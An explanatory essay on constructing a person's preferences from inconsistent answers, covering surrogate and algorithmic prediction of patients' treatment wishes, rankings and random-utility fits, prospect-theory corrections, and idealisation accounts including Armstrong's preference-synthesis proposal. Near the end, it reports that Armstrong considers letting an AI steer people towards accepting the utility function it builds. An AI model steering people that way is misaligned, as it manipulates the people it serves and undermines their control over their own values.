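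The pattern's welfare is then the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible, and Oesterheld expresses it as the sum of this welfare over every pattern at every time.

A method like this would give even the friend with cyclic preferences a single utility function. But the average depends on the scale of each function in it. Suppose there is a 60% probability that she values D at 1 and C at 0, and a 40% probability that she values C at 1 and D at 0. On average, D scores 0.6 and C scores 0.4. If we double the numbers in the less probable function, it still describes the same preferences, but C now scores 0.8, which is higher than D's 0.6. Oesterheld acknowledges this problem for comparisons between individuals and sets it aside.

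The proposal excludes reversed reward functions by assuming approximate rationality, as Dennett's intentional stance does, so it tends to give wrong results for people whose mistakes are systematic. For example, it would probably imply that the daily smoker wants to smoke. The calculation is also impossible to carry out, because it sums over all possible utility functions and uses a measure of simplicity that no computer can calculate. Oesterheld also denies that a pattern has a true utility function to discover, because in a purely physical world there is only the pattern.

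### How well relatives predict patients' choices

When a patient can no longer make decisions, most US states tell doctors to turn to a proxy, usually a relative or someone the patient named, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. Nobody can check the choice with an unconscious patient, so researchers ask healthy or competent people what they would want in imaginary situations, and separately ask their proxies to predict the answers.

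*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the results of the same researchers' 2006 review of 16 such studies. The review covered 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies and 151 scenarios, nearly all about life-saving treatment. In one, the question was whether doctors should try to restart the heart of someone who had spent months in a coma after a stroke. The proxies predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Proxies whom the patients had chosen did no better than those assigned by law, and in several studies doctors did worse than either.

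Later studies found similar results, but they varied widely. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* compares studies of dementia and similar conditions, in which agreement ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. The evidence on whether talking beforehand helps is mixed. Shalowitz and colleagues' review found no benefit, and *I Wish I Knew* cites research in which such talks only made proxies less likely to admit that they didn't know. But two studies from the 1990s in the dementia review found that proxies predicted better if they had discussed the patient's wishes or heard the patient talk about values.

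Proxies can predict wrongly for reasons other than ignorance of the patient's wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put aside their own, and suggests that some errors reflect different attitudes to risk. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which proxies' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to influence their recommendations. Some proxies don't try to predict the patient's wishes. In a survey cited by *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, 78% paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

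Percentages of correct predictions can also mislead. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs who considered whether the patient should receive a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke:

| | Patient would accept | Patient would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy predicts acceptance | 191 | 4 |
| Proxy predicts refusal | 4 | 1 |

The proxies were right in 96% of cases. But a doctor who assumed that everyone wanted the drug would have been right in 97.5%, and the proxies identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it. Statisticians allow for this with a measure called *kappa*, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect if the proxies had given the same mix of answers at random. Here chance alone gives 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951, so

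kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18,

where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In another of the study's scenarios it was slightly below zero. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes as far as saying that proxies are no more reliable than chance. That is too strong if chance means tossing a coin, given the 68% in the review, but it is close to the truth for this study.

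### Predicting patients' choices from data

If relatives do little better than a general rule, a hospital might use the rule. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule based on surveys of the US public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies 78.4%. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

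In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a *patient preference predictor*, which would use survey data about people of a similar age, sex, religion and background. The first version built with machine learning appeared in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). Its developers used data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic facts, another on the kind of data found in medical records, and a third on richer information about the person's preferences. All three models predicted better than the participants' partners, and the best was 70.6% accurate.

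Critics object that a patient's treatment should depend on the patient's own values and not on what similar people want. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a language model trained further on material by or about the individual patient. Nobody had fully built and tested one by April 2026, but related experiments suggest how it might perform. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 artificial patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Given 28 treatment choices by each patient, GPT-4 correctly predicted about 70% of that patient's other choices. Given only five, it predicted 53%, barely better than chance. A follow-up, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?* (2026), found that the results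 could depend on how the researchers worded the request. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well do better.

Another objection, from *Patient preference predictors revisited*, is that existing designs ignore how preferences vary with the setting, the moment and the people around the patient. More data can't fix this until someone decides which setting and moment should count.

### What "accurate" means when the answers conflict

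Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, concede that no one can fully verify a method's predictions for an incapacitated patient. The patient may have left no record of her preferences and may never recover. If she does recover, the illness may have changed the answer she would give. They recommend testing predictors on competent people and, where possible, on people who are about to lose capacity.

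Even these tests need a stable answer to compare with. According to a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, most patients' wishes about the end of life stay the same, but about 30% of patients change theirs unpredictably. Suppose a patient would accept resuscitation 70% of the times she was asked and refuse the rest, with no pattern. A proxy who always predicted "accept" would be right 70% of the time, and nobody could do better. Using her previous answer to predict her next one would be right only 58% of the time, the probability that she accepts twice or refuses twice (0.7² + 0.3²). A proxy who scores 70% might therefore know her as well as anyone could.

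For this reason, some researchers compare a prediction's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers. Earp and colleagues cite a language model built from interviews that was about 85% accurate, close to how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later. This standard is fairer than perfect agreement, but a predictor can score well on it by matching what people tend to say, whether or not they have thought about it.

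If her answers change with the frame, a predictor's score also depends on how the test is worded. Suppose she accepts an operation when the surgeon says that 90 patients in 100 survive it, and refuses when he says that 10 in 100 die. A predictor trained on surveys with the first wording could be right every time when tested with that wording and wrong every time with the other. Both scores would be accurate, but the surgeon could not use them to decide whether to operate.

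The friend's answers about the flats have the same effect without any change of wording or mood. A proxy who predicted all three answers correctly still wouldn't know which flat to rent for her.

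## How is a utility function calculated from inconsistent answers?

The friend's three answers about the flats conflict, and if the proxy asks about each pair only once, he or she can't tell which answer the friend holds least firmly. Suppose the proxy instead asks about each pair twenty times over several weeks. The friend picks D over C 14 times (70%), E over D 12 times (60%) and C over E 11 times (55%). The majorities still form a cycle, but the proxy can use the differences in their strength.

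### Overriding as few answers as possible

The simplest rule is to choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. A ranking with D above C, for example, contradicts the 6 answers in which she picked C over D.

| Ranking, best first | C and D | D and E | C and E | Answers overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, D, C | 6 | 8 | 11 | 25 |
| D, C, E | 6 | 12 | 9 | 27 |
| D, E, C | 6 | 12 | 11 | 29 |
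| C, E, D | 14 | 8 | 9 | 31 |
| E, C, D | 14 | 8 | 11 | 33 |
| C, D, E | 14 | 12 | 9 | 35 |

The ranking E, D, C does best. It respects the two larger majorities and overrides the smallest, so the proxy rents E.

Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, develop this rule into the *swaps index*. For each choice, they count the available options that a ranking places above the one the person took, then average the counts over all her choices. The index is the lowest average among all rankings. The friend's index is 25/60, or about 0.42, while a perfectly consistent person would score 0. The higher the score, the less a proxy should rely on the ranking with the lowest average.

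When she chooses between two flats, each answer that contradicts the ranking counts once. With larger menus, a choice counts once for each available flat ranked above it. If she picks C from all three flats, the ranking E, D, C places two flats above it, so the choice counts twice. An older measure, by Houtman and Maks, would count it once, the same as if she had picked D.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the rule finds a person's true ranking if, for every pair of options, she picks the better one more often than the worse one across the menus that contain both. Any other ranking has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them lowers the count, because it affects only the choices of one or the other, and she picks the better one more often. Repeating this leads to the true ranking, which therefore has the lowest count.

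The friend's majorities form a cycle, so they violate this condition under any ranking. Either she has no such ranking, or the cycle is due to chance. Chance is quite possible, because with twenty answers per pair, each percentage has a standard error of about 11 points. If two of her answers favouring E over C had favoured C instead, the ranking D, C, E would have won.

A ranking of flats also doesn't show how much better one flat is than another. The proxy can work that out by applying the same rule to gambles and considering only rankings that fit expected utility theory. Suppose someone faces each of the two Allais choices twenty times. She takes the safe option, S1, in 18 of the first and the risky option, R2, in 13 of the second. A utility above 10/11 for €250 million overrides 2 + 13 = 15 of her answers, compared with 18 + 7 = 25 for a utility below 10/11. The rule therefore puts the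 utility between 10/11 and 1. The proxy would need her answers about other gambles to narrow that range.

Inconsistency can also be measured in money. Apesteguia and Ballester describe Echenique, Lee and Shum's *money pump index* as weighting each cycle in a person's purchases by the amount a trader could extract from it. Suppose a shopper pays €20 for basket A in a week when basket B costs €17, and then pays €20 for B in a week when A costs €16. A trader could extract €3 + €4 = €7 from this cycle.

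This measures how serious the inconsistency is but doesn't produce a ranking. To get one, the proxy could add a rule, such as reversing whichever preference the person would pay least to act on. That can give a different result from counting answers. Suppose the friend prefers C to E only after a weekend in the woods, but would then pay €600 to have C instead of E, while she would never pay more than €300 for D over C or €250 for E over D. She would pay least for E over D, so the proxy reverses that preference, gets the ranking D, C, E, and rents D.

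Both rules depend on a normative assumption about what makes a preference weak. Counting answers treats what she chooses most often as what she wants, and gives every answer equal weight. The proxy can therefore influence the result by asking more questions in one frame than in another. Frequency is also misleading if she often overlooks a good option, for instance because the agent lists it on the last page. Apesteguia and Ballester acknowledge this problem and propose a modified index for it.

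Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more cautious rule, which ranks one option above another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. The friend picked each flat over every other flat at least six times, so this rule wouldn't rank any of them.

### Treating inconsistency as random error

A proxy could instead suppose that the friend has a stable utility for each flat but judges it with some error each time. This is a *random utility model*. In its most common form, the chance that she picks X over Y is

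P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(X) − u(Y))),

so she splits her choices evenly if the utilities are equal, and picks X more often the further it is ahead.

The proxy sets u(C) = 0. She chose D over C 70% of the time, which on its own would put D at 0.85. She chose E over D 60% of the time, which would put E 0.41 higher, at about 1.25. With those utilities, she should pick E over C 78% of the time, but she did so only 45% of the time. No utilities fit all three percentages, so the proxy chooses the ones that make her sixty answers most probable, which are 0 for C, 0.34 for D and 0.27 for E.

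| | Her answers | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|
| D over C | 70% | 58% |
| E over D | 60% | 48% |
| C over E | 55% | 43% |

The proxy now rents D, although the swaps index favoured E on the same sixty answers. When each pair comes up equally often, this model ranks the flats by how many times she chose each one: 22 for D, 21 for E and 17 for C. D did much better against C than E did, and this counts in the model as indirect evidence that D is better than E. The swaps index gives more weight to her direct comparisons of D and E, where she chose E 12 times and D 8 times.

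The model fits poorly, but not poorly enough to reject it. If she had these utilities, a misfit this large would occur about 7% of the time. If she had given a hundred answers per pair with the same percentages, the misfit would be far too large to attribute to chance.

The sizes of the gaps also depend on the kind of error the proxy assumes. In a *tremble model*, she picks the better option except for occasional slips, which are as likely when the options are far apart as when they are close. If she chooses D 70% of the time, the proxy can then infer how often she slips, but not how much better D is. Even without trembles, how often she chooses an option may not show how strongly she prefers it. She would almost always choose a flat identical to D but €1 cheaper to rent over D itself, though it's hardly any better. A proxy who needs utilities for decisions under risk should therefore fit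 the model to her choices between gambles, where the size of the gaps affects which gamble she should prefer.

The normative assumption is that variation in her answers carries no information about what she wants, so the proxy keeps the stable utilities and discards the errors instead of imitating them. Li, Li and Wakker (2013) remark in *If nudge cannot be applied* that nobody would want a doctor, a judge or a waiter to decide by tossing a coin. But the assumption is wrong for the professor who meets her student at whichever place is nearest that day. All her choices are right, and averaging them would send her to the same place every day.

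### Why two ways of asking disagree

Random errors tend to cancel out if the proxy asks often enough, but some inconsistencies remain because one type of question regularly gets higher numbers than another.

To find a probability equivalent, an interviewer adjusts the odds of the gamble. To find a *certainty equivalent*, the interviewer holds the gamble fixed and adjusts the sure outcome until the person finds the two equally good. Under expected utility theory, the two methods must agree. If a person finds 10 years of life for sure as good as a gamble with a 60% chance of 40 years and a 40% chance of death, then their certainty equivalent for that gamble should be 10 years, but people usually give a larger number.

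Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, tested a way to correct this. The analysis left out three of the 51 participants, including two who refused to make trade-offs. The other 48 each gave five certainty equivalents, for chances between 10% and 90%, and five probability equivalents. Half started with each kind of question. The median participant considered an even chance of 40 years as good as 12 years for sure, which gives 12 years a utility of 0.50. But the median probability equivalent for 10 years was 0.60. Taken at face value, these answers give 10 years of life a higher utility than 12.

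The gap can't arise just because people treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. Suppose someone treats a 60% chance as if it were 47%. If she answers 10 years to the first kind of question, the utility of 10 years is 0.47. The second kind presents the same 60% chance, so she should treat it as 47% and answer 10 years again. Any theory that only transforms probabilities predicts this match, and Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) built their experiments around testing it in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*.

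Hershey and Schoemaker suggested that the answers differ because the *reference point*, the outcome from which a person measures gains and losses, changes between the questions. Bleichrodt and colleagues adopted this explanation. People seem to take their reference point from whatever stays fixed while the interviewer adjusts the rest. In a probability-equivalent question, the sure 10 years stays fixed, so the gamble looks like a chance to gain 30 years and a risk of losing 10. In a certainty-equivalent question, the sure outcome keeps changing, and people appear, from the data, to start from death, so every year counts as a gain. Most people are *loss averse*, meaning a loss affects them more than a gain of the same size, so they demand better odds in the first question than in the second.

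### Estimating the distortion and removing it

The corrective procedure uses a version of *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose under risk. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) set out the model in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*. If a gamble gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise, and the reference point r lies between them, its value is

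u(r) + w⁺(p)[u(best) − u(r)] − λ w⁻(1 − p)[u(r) − u(worst)].

Here λ measures loss aversion and is above 1 for someone who is loss averse. The functions w⁺ and w⁻ turn the probabilities of gains and losses into the weights the person gives them. If λ is 1 and the weights equal the probabilities, u(r) cancels out and the formula reduces to expected utility.

Now set u(best) = 1 and u(worst) = 0, and suppose someone's probability equivalent for x is p. The reference point is x, and she finds the gamble exactly as good as x, so the weighted gain must equal the weighted loss:

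w⁺(p)[1 − u(x)] = λ w⁻(1 − p) u(x).

Solving for u(x) gives

u(x) = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ w⁻(1 − p)].

If she takes probabilities at face value, this simplifies to p / [1 + (1 − p)(λ − 1)].

Suppose a patient has impaired vision, and her probability equivalent for it is 0.91, with perfect vision as the best outcome and blindness as the worst. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate of λ, from choices about money, was 2.25. Without probability weighting, the corrected utility is

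0.91 / (1 + 0.09 × 1.25) = 0.91 / 1.1125 ≈ 0.82.

Correcting her answer can reverse a decision. Li and colleagues consider a treatment that restores perfect vision with a probability of 0.90 and otherwise causes blindness, so its expected utility is 0.90. A proxy who takes her answer literally compares this with 0.91 and refuses the treatment, while a proxy who corrects her answer compares it with 0.82 and accepts. Any value of λ above about 1.12 reverses the decision.

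The 2001 procedure took its values for loss aversion and probability weighting from earlier research on prospect theory. A proxy with enough answers can estimate them for the individual. Suppose the patient's certainty equivalents imply a utility of 0.85 for her present vision. If she counts everything in those questions as a gain and takes probabilities at face value, 0.85 is her utility, and her probability equivalent reveals λ:

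0.91 × 0.15 = λ × 0.09 × 0.85, so λ ≈ 1.8.

The proxy then keeps 0.85 but resets λ to 1 for every decision about her, so the loss aversion it used to explain her answers doesn't affect what it chooses for her.

Estimating probability weighting takes more questions, because the researcher first needs utilities that don't depend on it. The *trade-off method* provides them by keeping the odds the same. Suppose raising the prize on heads from 0 to 3 years makes up for a certain cut in the prize on tails, and raising it from 3 to 7 years makes up for the same cut again. The two increases then have equal utility however the person weights the chance of heads, because that chance is the same in both cases. The 2001 experiment obtained six such steps from each participant. Once the researcher knows a person's utilities, they can use that person's answers at other odds to work out how the person weights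 probabilities.

Tversky and Kahneman found that people typically overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones. They described the pattern with the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

with a median γ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A γ of 1 means no distortion. Applied to the median answers of the 48 participants, the two corrections work as follows:

| | Utility of 10 years | Utility of 12 years |
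|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Loss aversion removed | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Probability weighting also removed | 0.35 | 0.42 |

Correcting for loss aversion alone makes 12 years better than 10. With both corrections, each answer implies about 0.035 per year. Bleichrodt and colleagues report that the procedure removed the discrepancy between the two methods across their experiment.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, ran a more demanding test. They asked 99 students to imagine living in perfect health until 50 and then spending their last 20 years with an illness. The students gave probability equivalents for three such illnesses, and said how many years in full health would be as good as 20 years with each. Someone who answers 15 years gives the illness a utility of 15/20 = 0.75. Lipman and colleagues then corrected the utilities for each student's own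 measured loss aversion and probability weighting, and for students caring less about later years than earlier ones. The two kinds of question gave significantly different utilities before the correction, but not after.

If two corrected methods agree, that supports the explanation that loss aversion made them disagree before. The figure they agree on may still not be what the person wants, because both methods might be distorted in some other way. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommended the procedure only when nobody can discuss the conflicting answers with the person.

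### What the proxy has to choose

Sugden generalises the corrective procedure into a scheme with three parts, written (D, N, ρ). D is a descriptive theory of how the person chooses, and P(D) is the set of preferences it allows. N is a normative theory of consistent preferences, and P(N) is the set of preferences that satisfy it. The function ρ turns each member of P(D) into a member of P(N). In the 2001 procedure, D is prospect theory, N is expected utility theory, and ρ keeps the utility function and sets λ and both γs to 1.

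He considers two conditions a proxy might want such a scheme to meet. *Inclusion* requires the descriptive theory to allow every preference that is consistent under the normative theory. *Conservation* requires ρ to leave already consistent preferences unchanged. A proxy can satisfy both by starting with a descriptive model that has several parameters, keeping some as estimated, and setting the rest to values that reduce the model to the normative theory.

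The random-error model also fits this pattern, since the calculation keeps the stable utilities and sets the size of the errors to zero. The swaps index instead finds the nearest consistent ranking without first explaining the person's answers. Sugden calls a similar step, fitting expected utility theory directly to someone's choices, *direct regularisation*. *Regularisation* here means making a person's preferences consistent without claiming that she made a mistake. For the patient with impaired vision, a direct fit to both kinds of answer might give about 0.88, halfway between 0.91 and 0.85, whereas the corrective procedure gives 0.85.

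According to Sugden, the proxy chooses all three parts, within limits set by the evidence. His comparison of two versions of prospect theory shows how much can depend on D. In the 2001 version, some of a person's caution comes from her utility function, which the proxy keeps. In Tversky and Kahneman's version, nearly all of her caution about modest sums comes from loss aversion, probability weighting and *diminishing sensitivity*, the tendency for each extra euro gained or lost to matter less the further it is from the reference point.

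Suppose someone is indifferent between €40 for sure and an even chance of €100, sees both as gains, and takes probabilities at face value. With the 2001 version, the proxy concludes that €40 has half the utility of €100. With the other version, the proxy attributes her answer to diminishing sensitivity, removes that effect, and gives €40 only 40% of the utility of €100. If the next choice is between €45 for sure and an even chance of €100, the first proxy takes the €45 and the second takes the gamble. Both versions can describe her past choices equally well, so her answer can't show which proxy is right.

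Bleichrodt and colleagues chose their version partly because it separates utility from loss aversion, which makes the correction easier. Sugden thinks this reason is good enough for a proxy who only needs consistent preferences to work with, but not for someone who claims to be uncovering the person's true preferences.

### Where the calculations go wrong

Systematic distortions are most harmful when a proxy counts answers or averages out errors. If an interviewer asks the patient for her probability equivalent a hundred times, her answers may cluster tightly around 0.91, and the proxy will become very confident in a figure that loss aversion has inflated. Including certainty equivalents helps, but the result then depends on the proportion of each type of answer. Equal numbers of each give an average of 0.88, which favours the treatment, while nine probability equivalents for every certainty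 equivalent give 0.904, which rules it out.

The corrective procedure can deal with this distortion because its model includes loss aversion, but it can't correct distortions the model leaves out. For example, a patient who lost some of her sight last week may exaggerate how bad impaired vision is and give low answers to both kinds of question. Her answers would then be consistent with each other, so the procedure would not correct them.

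When data are scarce, every method relies on something besides the person's answers. If the friend answers once about each pair of flats, three rankings tie on the swaps index because each overrides one answer. The random-error model gives all three flats the same utility, since she chose each once. The proxy then has to break the tie another way, perhaps by asking how much she would pay for each move.

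With a single probability equivalent, the corrective procedure still gives an exact figure, but it has to use a λ estimated from other people, which is risky for an individual. In the 2001 experiment, ten of the 48 participants considered an even chance of 40 years as good as exactly 10 years for sure. When they gave a probability equivalent for 10 years, five answered more than 50%, as loss aversion predicts, and five answered less, including one who answered 25%. For this person, the standard correction for loss aversion lowers 0.25 to 0.13, further from the 0.50 implied by the certainty equivalent. A health service that averages over thousands of people can tolerate such errors, but a proxy for one patient should measure that patient's loss aversion if there is time. Lipman and colleagues measured it for each student in sessions that took about 55 minutes.

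The descriptive model may also be wrong. Correcting for probability weighting as well as loss aversion, using Tversky and Kahneman's figures, lowers the patient's 0.91 to 0.67 instead of 0.82. Both corrected values favour a treatment with a 90% chance of success, but only 0.67 favours one with a 75% chance. Researchers also disagree about the shape of the utility curve. *Prospect theory in the health domain* (2013) reports that utility for losses of life-years is concave, so each further year lost hurts more than the one before, but Lipman and colleagues found the opposite.

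The correction also depends on the person's reference point, which nobody observes. Lipman and colleagues stress that the correction formula holds only if the person takes the sure outcome as her reference point, and they cite evidence that people use several different ones. If the patient's reference point is blindness, perhaps because her doctor has warned her to expect it, every outcome is a gain to her. Loss aversion then has no effect on her answer, and if she takes probabilities at face value, 0.91 needs no correction. The proxy who lowers it to 0.82 exposes her to a 10% risk of blindness that she would rather not take.

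Using the wrong error model usually does less harm to the ranking of options than to the estimated gaps in utility between them. Apesteguia and Ballester's theorem covers both random utility models and tremble models, so with enough data the swaps index gives the right ranking whichever of them is true. But a proxy who fits a random utility model to someone who only trembles will still misjudge how far apart her options are.

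A proxy who has not yet asked the questions can avoid some of these problems by making both options gambles. In a 2005 experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, 65 economics students attended five paid sessions at least a week apart, each using a different method of measuring the utility of ill health. In two of the methods, both options were gambles. For instance, a student might compare a 35% chance of living with an illness against some chance r of living in full health, with death otherwise in each case. If she finds them equally good at r = 0.28, the utility of the illness is 0.28/0.35 = 0.8. Prospect theory explained the students' answers better than expected utility theory when one option was certain, but it had no advantage when both were gambles. Answers to questions with two gambles may therefore need no correction, although these students overweighted small probabilities less than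 people usually do.

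## What would the person want after reflection?

If a patient who has just lost some of her sight exaggerates in every answer how bad the loss is, no calculation from those answers can correct the exaggeration. A proxy could instead ask what she would choose if she knew how people come to live with impaired vision and had time to reflect. Philosophers call it *idealisation* when a proxy serves the preferences a person would have with better information and reasoning, rather than the ones she reports today. Economists who apply the same idea to inconsistent choices call it *preference purification*.

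A proxy could also use idealisation to decide which conflicting answers to set aside. With the swaps index, it overrides the answers a person gives least often. An idealising proxy would instead override the ones she would take back herself, which would give her a better reason to accept the result.

### What should the proxy improve?

John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her *true* preferences. In his 1977 account, her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted social policy to satisfy people's preferences, but he thought it would be absurd to satisfy those based on mistakes. He also excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy or malice, even if they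 are well informed. In his view, we help people get what they want out of goodwill towards everyone, and goodwill can't require us to help one person hurt another.

In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed testing desires one at a time through a process he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. A person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, vividly and at the right moments, while nobody praises, blames or rewards her. A desire is rational if it survives this process. Someone who craves money because she grew up poor might find that the craving fades as she dwells on how secure she now is. Brandt allowed only facts and logic because he wanted to criticise desires without assuming any values. But picturing facts vividly can also distort desires. Allan Gibbard objected that someone who vividly pictured what goes on inside people's bodies might no longer be able to eat in company, but this would not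 show that his wish to dine with friends was irrational.

In his 1986 version, Peter Railton introduces an *ideal advisor*. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller, feels miserable and wants a glass of milk because milk comforts him. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton holds that a person's good is what a fully informed and error-free version of her would want her *actual* self to want.

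The word "actual" matters because a fully informed version of the friend might choose differently for herself than for the actual friend. She would see no point in visiting a flat before signing the lease, since she would already know about the damp. If the proxy copied that choice, the actual friend would sign without seeing the flat. But the informed friend would advise the actual friend to visit first.

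In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed *coherent extrapolated volition* as a goal for a future AI powerful enough to reshape the world. The AI should do roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky wanted to keep programmers from making the moral errors of their own time permanent. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give him box B, and Fred would agree at once if someone told him where the diamond was. Yudkowsky called the gap between a person's present wish and the extrapolated one *distance*. At a great distance, Fred might not recognise the extrapolated wish even after a long explanation.

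Yudkowsky asked for more than Harsanyi or Railton did. A friend with perfect information might still be vain about the size of her flat. If she wishes she weren't, his extrapolation of her wishes would remove the vanity too. He also wanted an AI to act only where different people's extrapolated wishes agree, and to extrapolate in a way that people would want.

### Armstrong's synthesis

These accounts describe the idealised person but give a proxy no procedure for working out what she wants. Stuart Armstrong, whose theorem with Mindermann shows that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, outlined such a procedure in 2019 for a future AI to carry out. He explained it in the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). His procedure idealises the person much less than Yudkowsky's account does.

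The procedure starts from *partial preferences*. When someone thinks she would rather see a film with a friend than alone, she compares two situations in a small mental model that leaves out nearly everything else. Armstrong builds his account of her preferences from such judgements. His theorem about behaviour doesn't apply to them because they are part of how she thinks, but he accepts that calling them her preferences is a normative assumption. She has only a few in mind at any moment, so the AI works out how she would answer brief hypothetical questions. It avoids long ones because she could form new views while considering them. It gives less weight to her answers about bizarre situations, where her concepts may break down.

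At this stage, the AI sets aside the person's false beliefs. Suppose a man wants to date a particular person because he thinks it would make him happy and respected. The AI records that he wants to be happy and respected. If he is deluded about what the relationship would bring, the AI would discourage it, much as Fred's helper hands Fred the other box.

Next, the AI groups similar partial preferences and extends them to new cases, so that a wish for company at one film becomes part of a general liking for films and company. It puts the resulting preferences on a common scale, weights each by how strongly she feels it, and adds them up. Armstrong's preferred scale gives the best outcome 1 and the average outcome 0. For the three flats, if the steps between them are equal on each criterion, this gives:

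| | Size | Commute | Nature | Total with weights 3, 2, 2 | Total with weights 1.5, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Flat D | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat E | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |

With equal weights, all three flats would score 0. If the friend feels more strongly about size, as in the fourth column, E wins.

She may also have *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about her own preferences. Suppose she suspects that she wants a large flat mainly to impress her colleagues, and wishes she cared less about size. If the AI responds by halving the weight on size, as in the last column, C ranks first. If her wish were weaker and the AI cut the weight by only a tenth, E would still rank first, because Armstrong doesn't let meta-preferences automatically override the preferences they are about.

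Armstrong uses a different rule for preferences about what kind of person to be, because he thinks they are easier to lose. Suppose she wants to be both a good friend and a good violinist. One life scores 9 and 1 on these, and another scores 5 and 4. Adding the scores favours the first life, by 10 to 9. Armstrong's default rule is closer to comparing the lowest scores, which favours the second, by 4 to 1.

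Finally, she may have views about the method, such as that her more considered preferences should count more. The AI combines these views by the default method, then uses the result to change how it combines her other preferences. Armstrong limits such changes so that the process always reaches an answer. Each meta-preference can affect only preferences on lower levels, because otherwise some would increase their own weight. For example, "I want a simple moral system" is itself a simple preference, so giving simple preferences more weight would strengthen it too. She can ask for simple preferences to get extra weight, but she can't require the final utility function to be simple.

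The procedure corrects the person's false beliefs but does not improve her character. A bigot's utility function will still reflect the bigotry unless it rests on false beliefs or the bigot wishes to be rid of it. Harsanyi would exclude malice at this point, while Armstrong would deal with it later, when combining different people's utility functions.

### Does the result have to be a utility function?

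Some readers of the proposal doubt that a utility function is the right form for human values. People care about rules, promises and how they reach their goals, and translating any of these into numbers could introduce errors. When the Future of Life Institute interviewer asked about alternatives, Armstrong replied that a utility function can represent almost anything. For example, it can assign 1 to obeying every rule and 0 to breaking any. He conceded that such a function acts more like a prohibition than like something to maximise. His reply shows that a utility function could represent these values, but not that an AI would find the right one.

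He wants a function mainly for stability. Without one, he says, people's preferences change with the order in which they see their options. But a fixed plan or a record of past refusals can also provide stability.

Armstrong also denies that the person's head contains a correct function that his procedure could miss. He says he is constructing a function, and he aims for an adequate one, meaning that small changes in the method shouldn't lead to disaster. If someone is torn between two moral theories, weighting the theories 45% and 55% instead of equally might greatly change what a powerful AI does, but the outcome should be about as good by the person's present standards.

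This answers the objection that the function isn't the *true* one, but it makes the choice of method matter more, since there is nothing else to check the result against. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* objects that too many parts of the procedure are designed by hand. It adds that people often describe how to combine their own preferences in ways that would be disastrous if an AI followed them. After working through an example in *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong suspected that there was a cleaner way to combine partial preferences. He put the chance of reaching a safe AI by this route at 10% or a little more. He also expects people to reject almost any function a machine gives them, so he considers letting the AI steer them towards accepting it.

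### What people do when they see their inconsistencies

Idealisation assumes, among other things, that people would withdraw their conflicting answers if they noticed them, and experiments can test this. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some students chose one plan when they saw its risks unfold in two stages, and another when they saw the same overall chances in a single stage. The researchers showed them both choices on one screen and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students who thought it didn't could change either choice. The researchers also asked students whose choices formed a cycle to rank the options, but let them tick a box to refuse.

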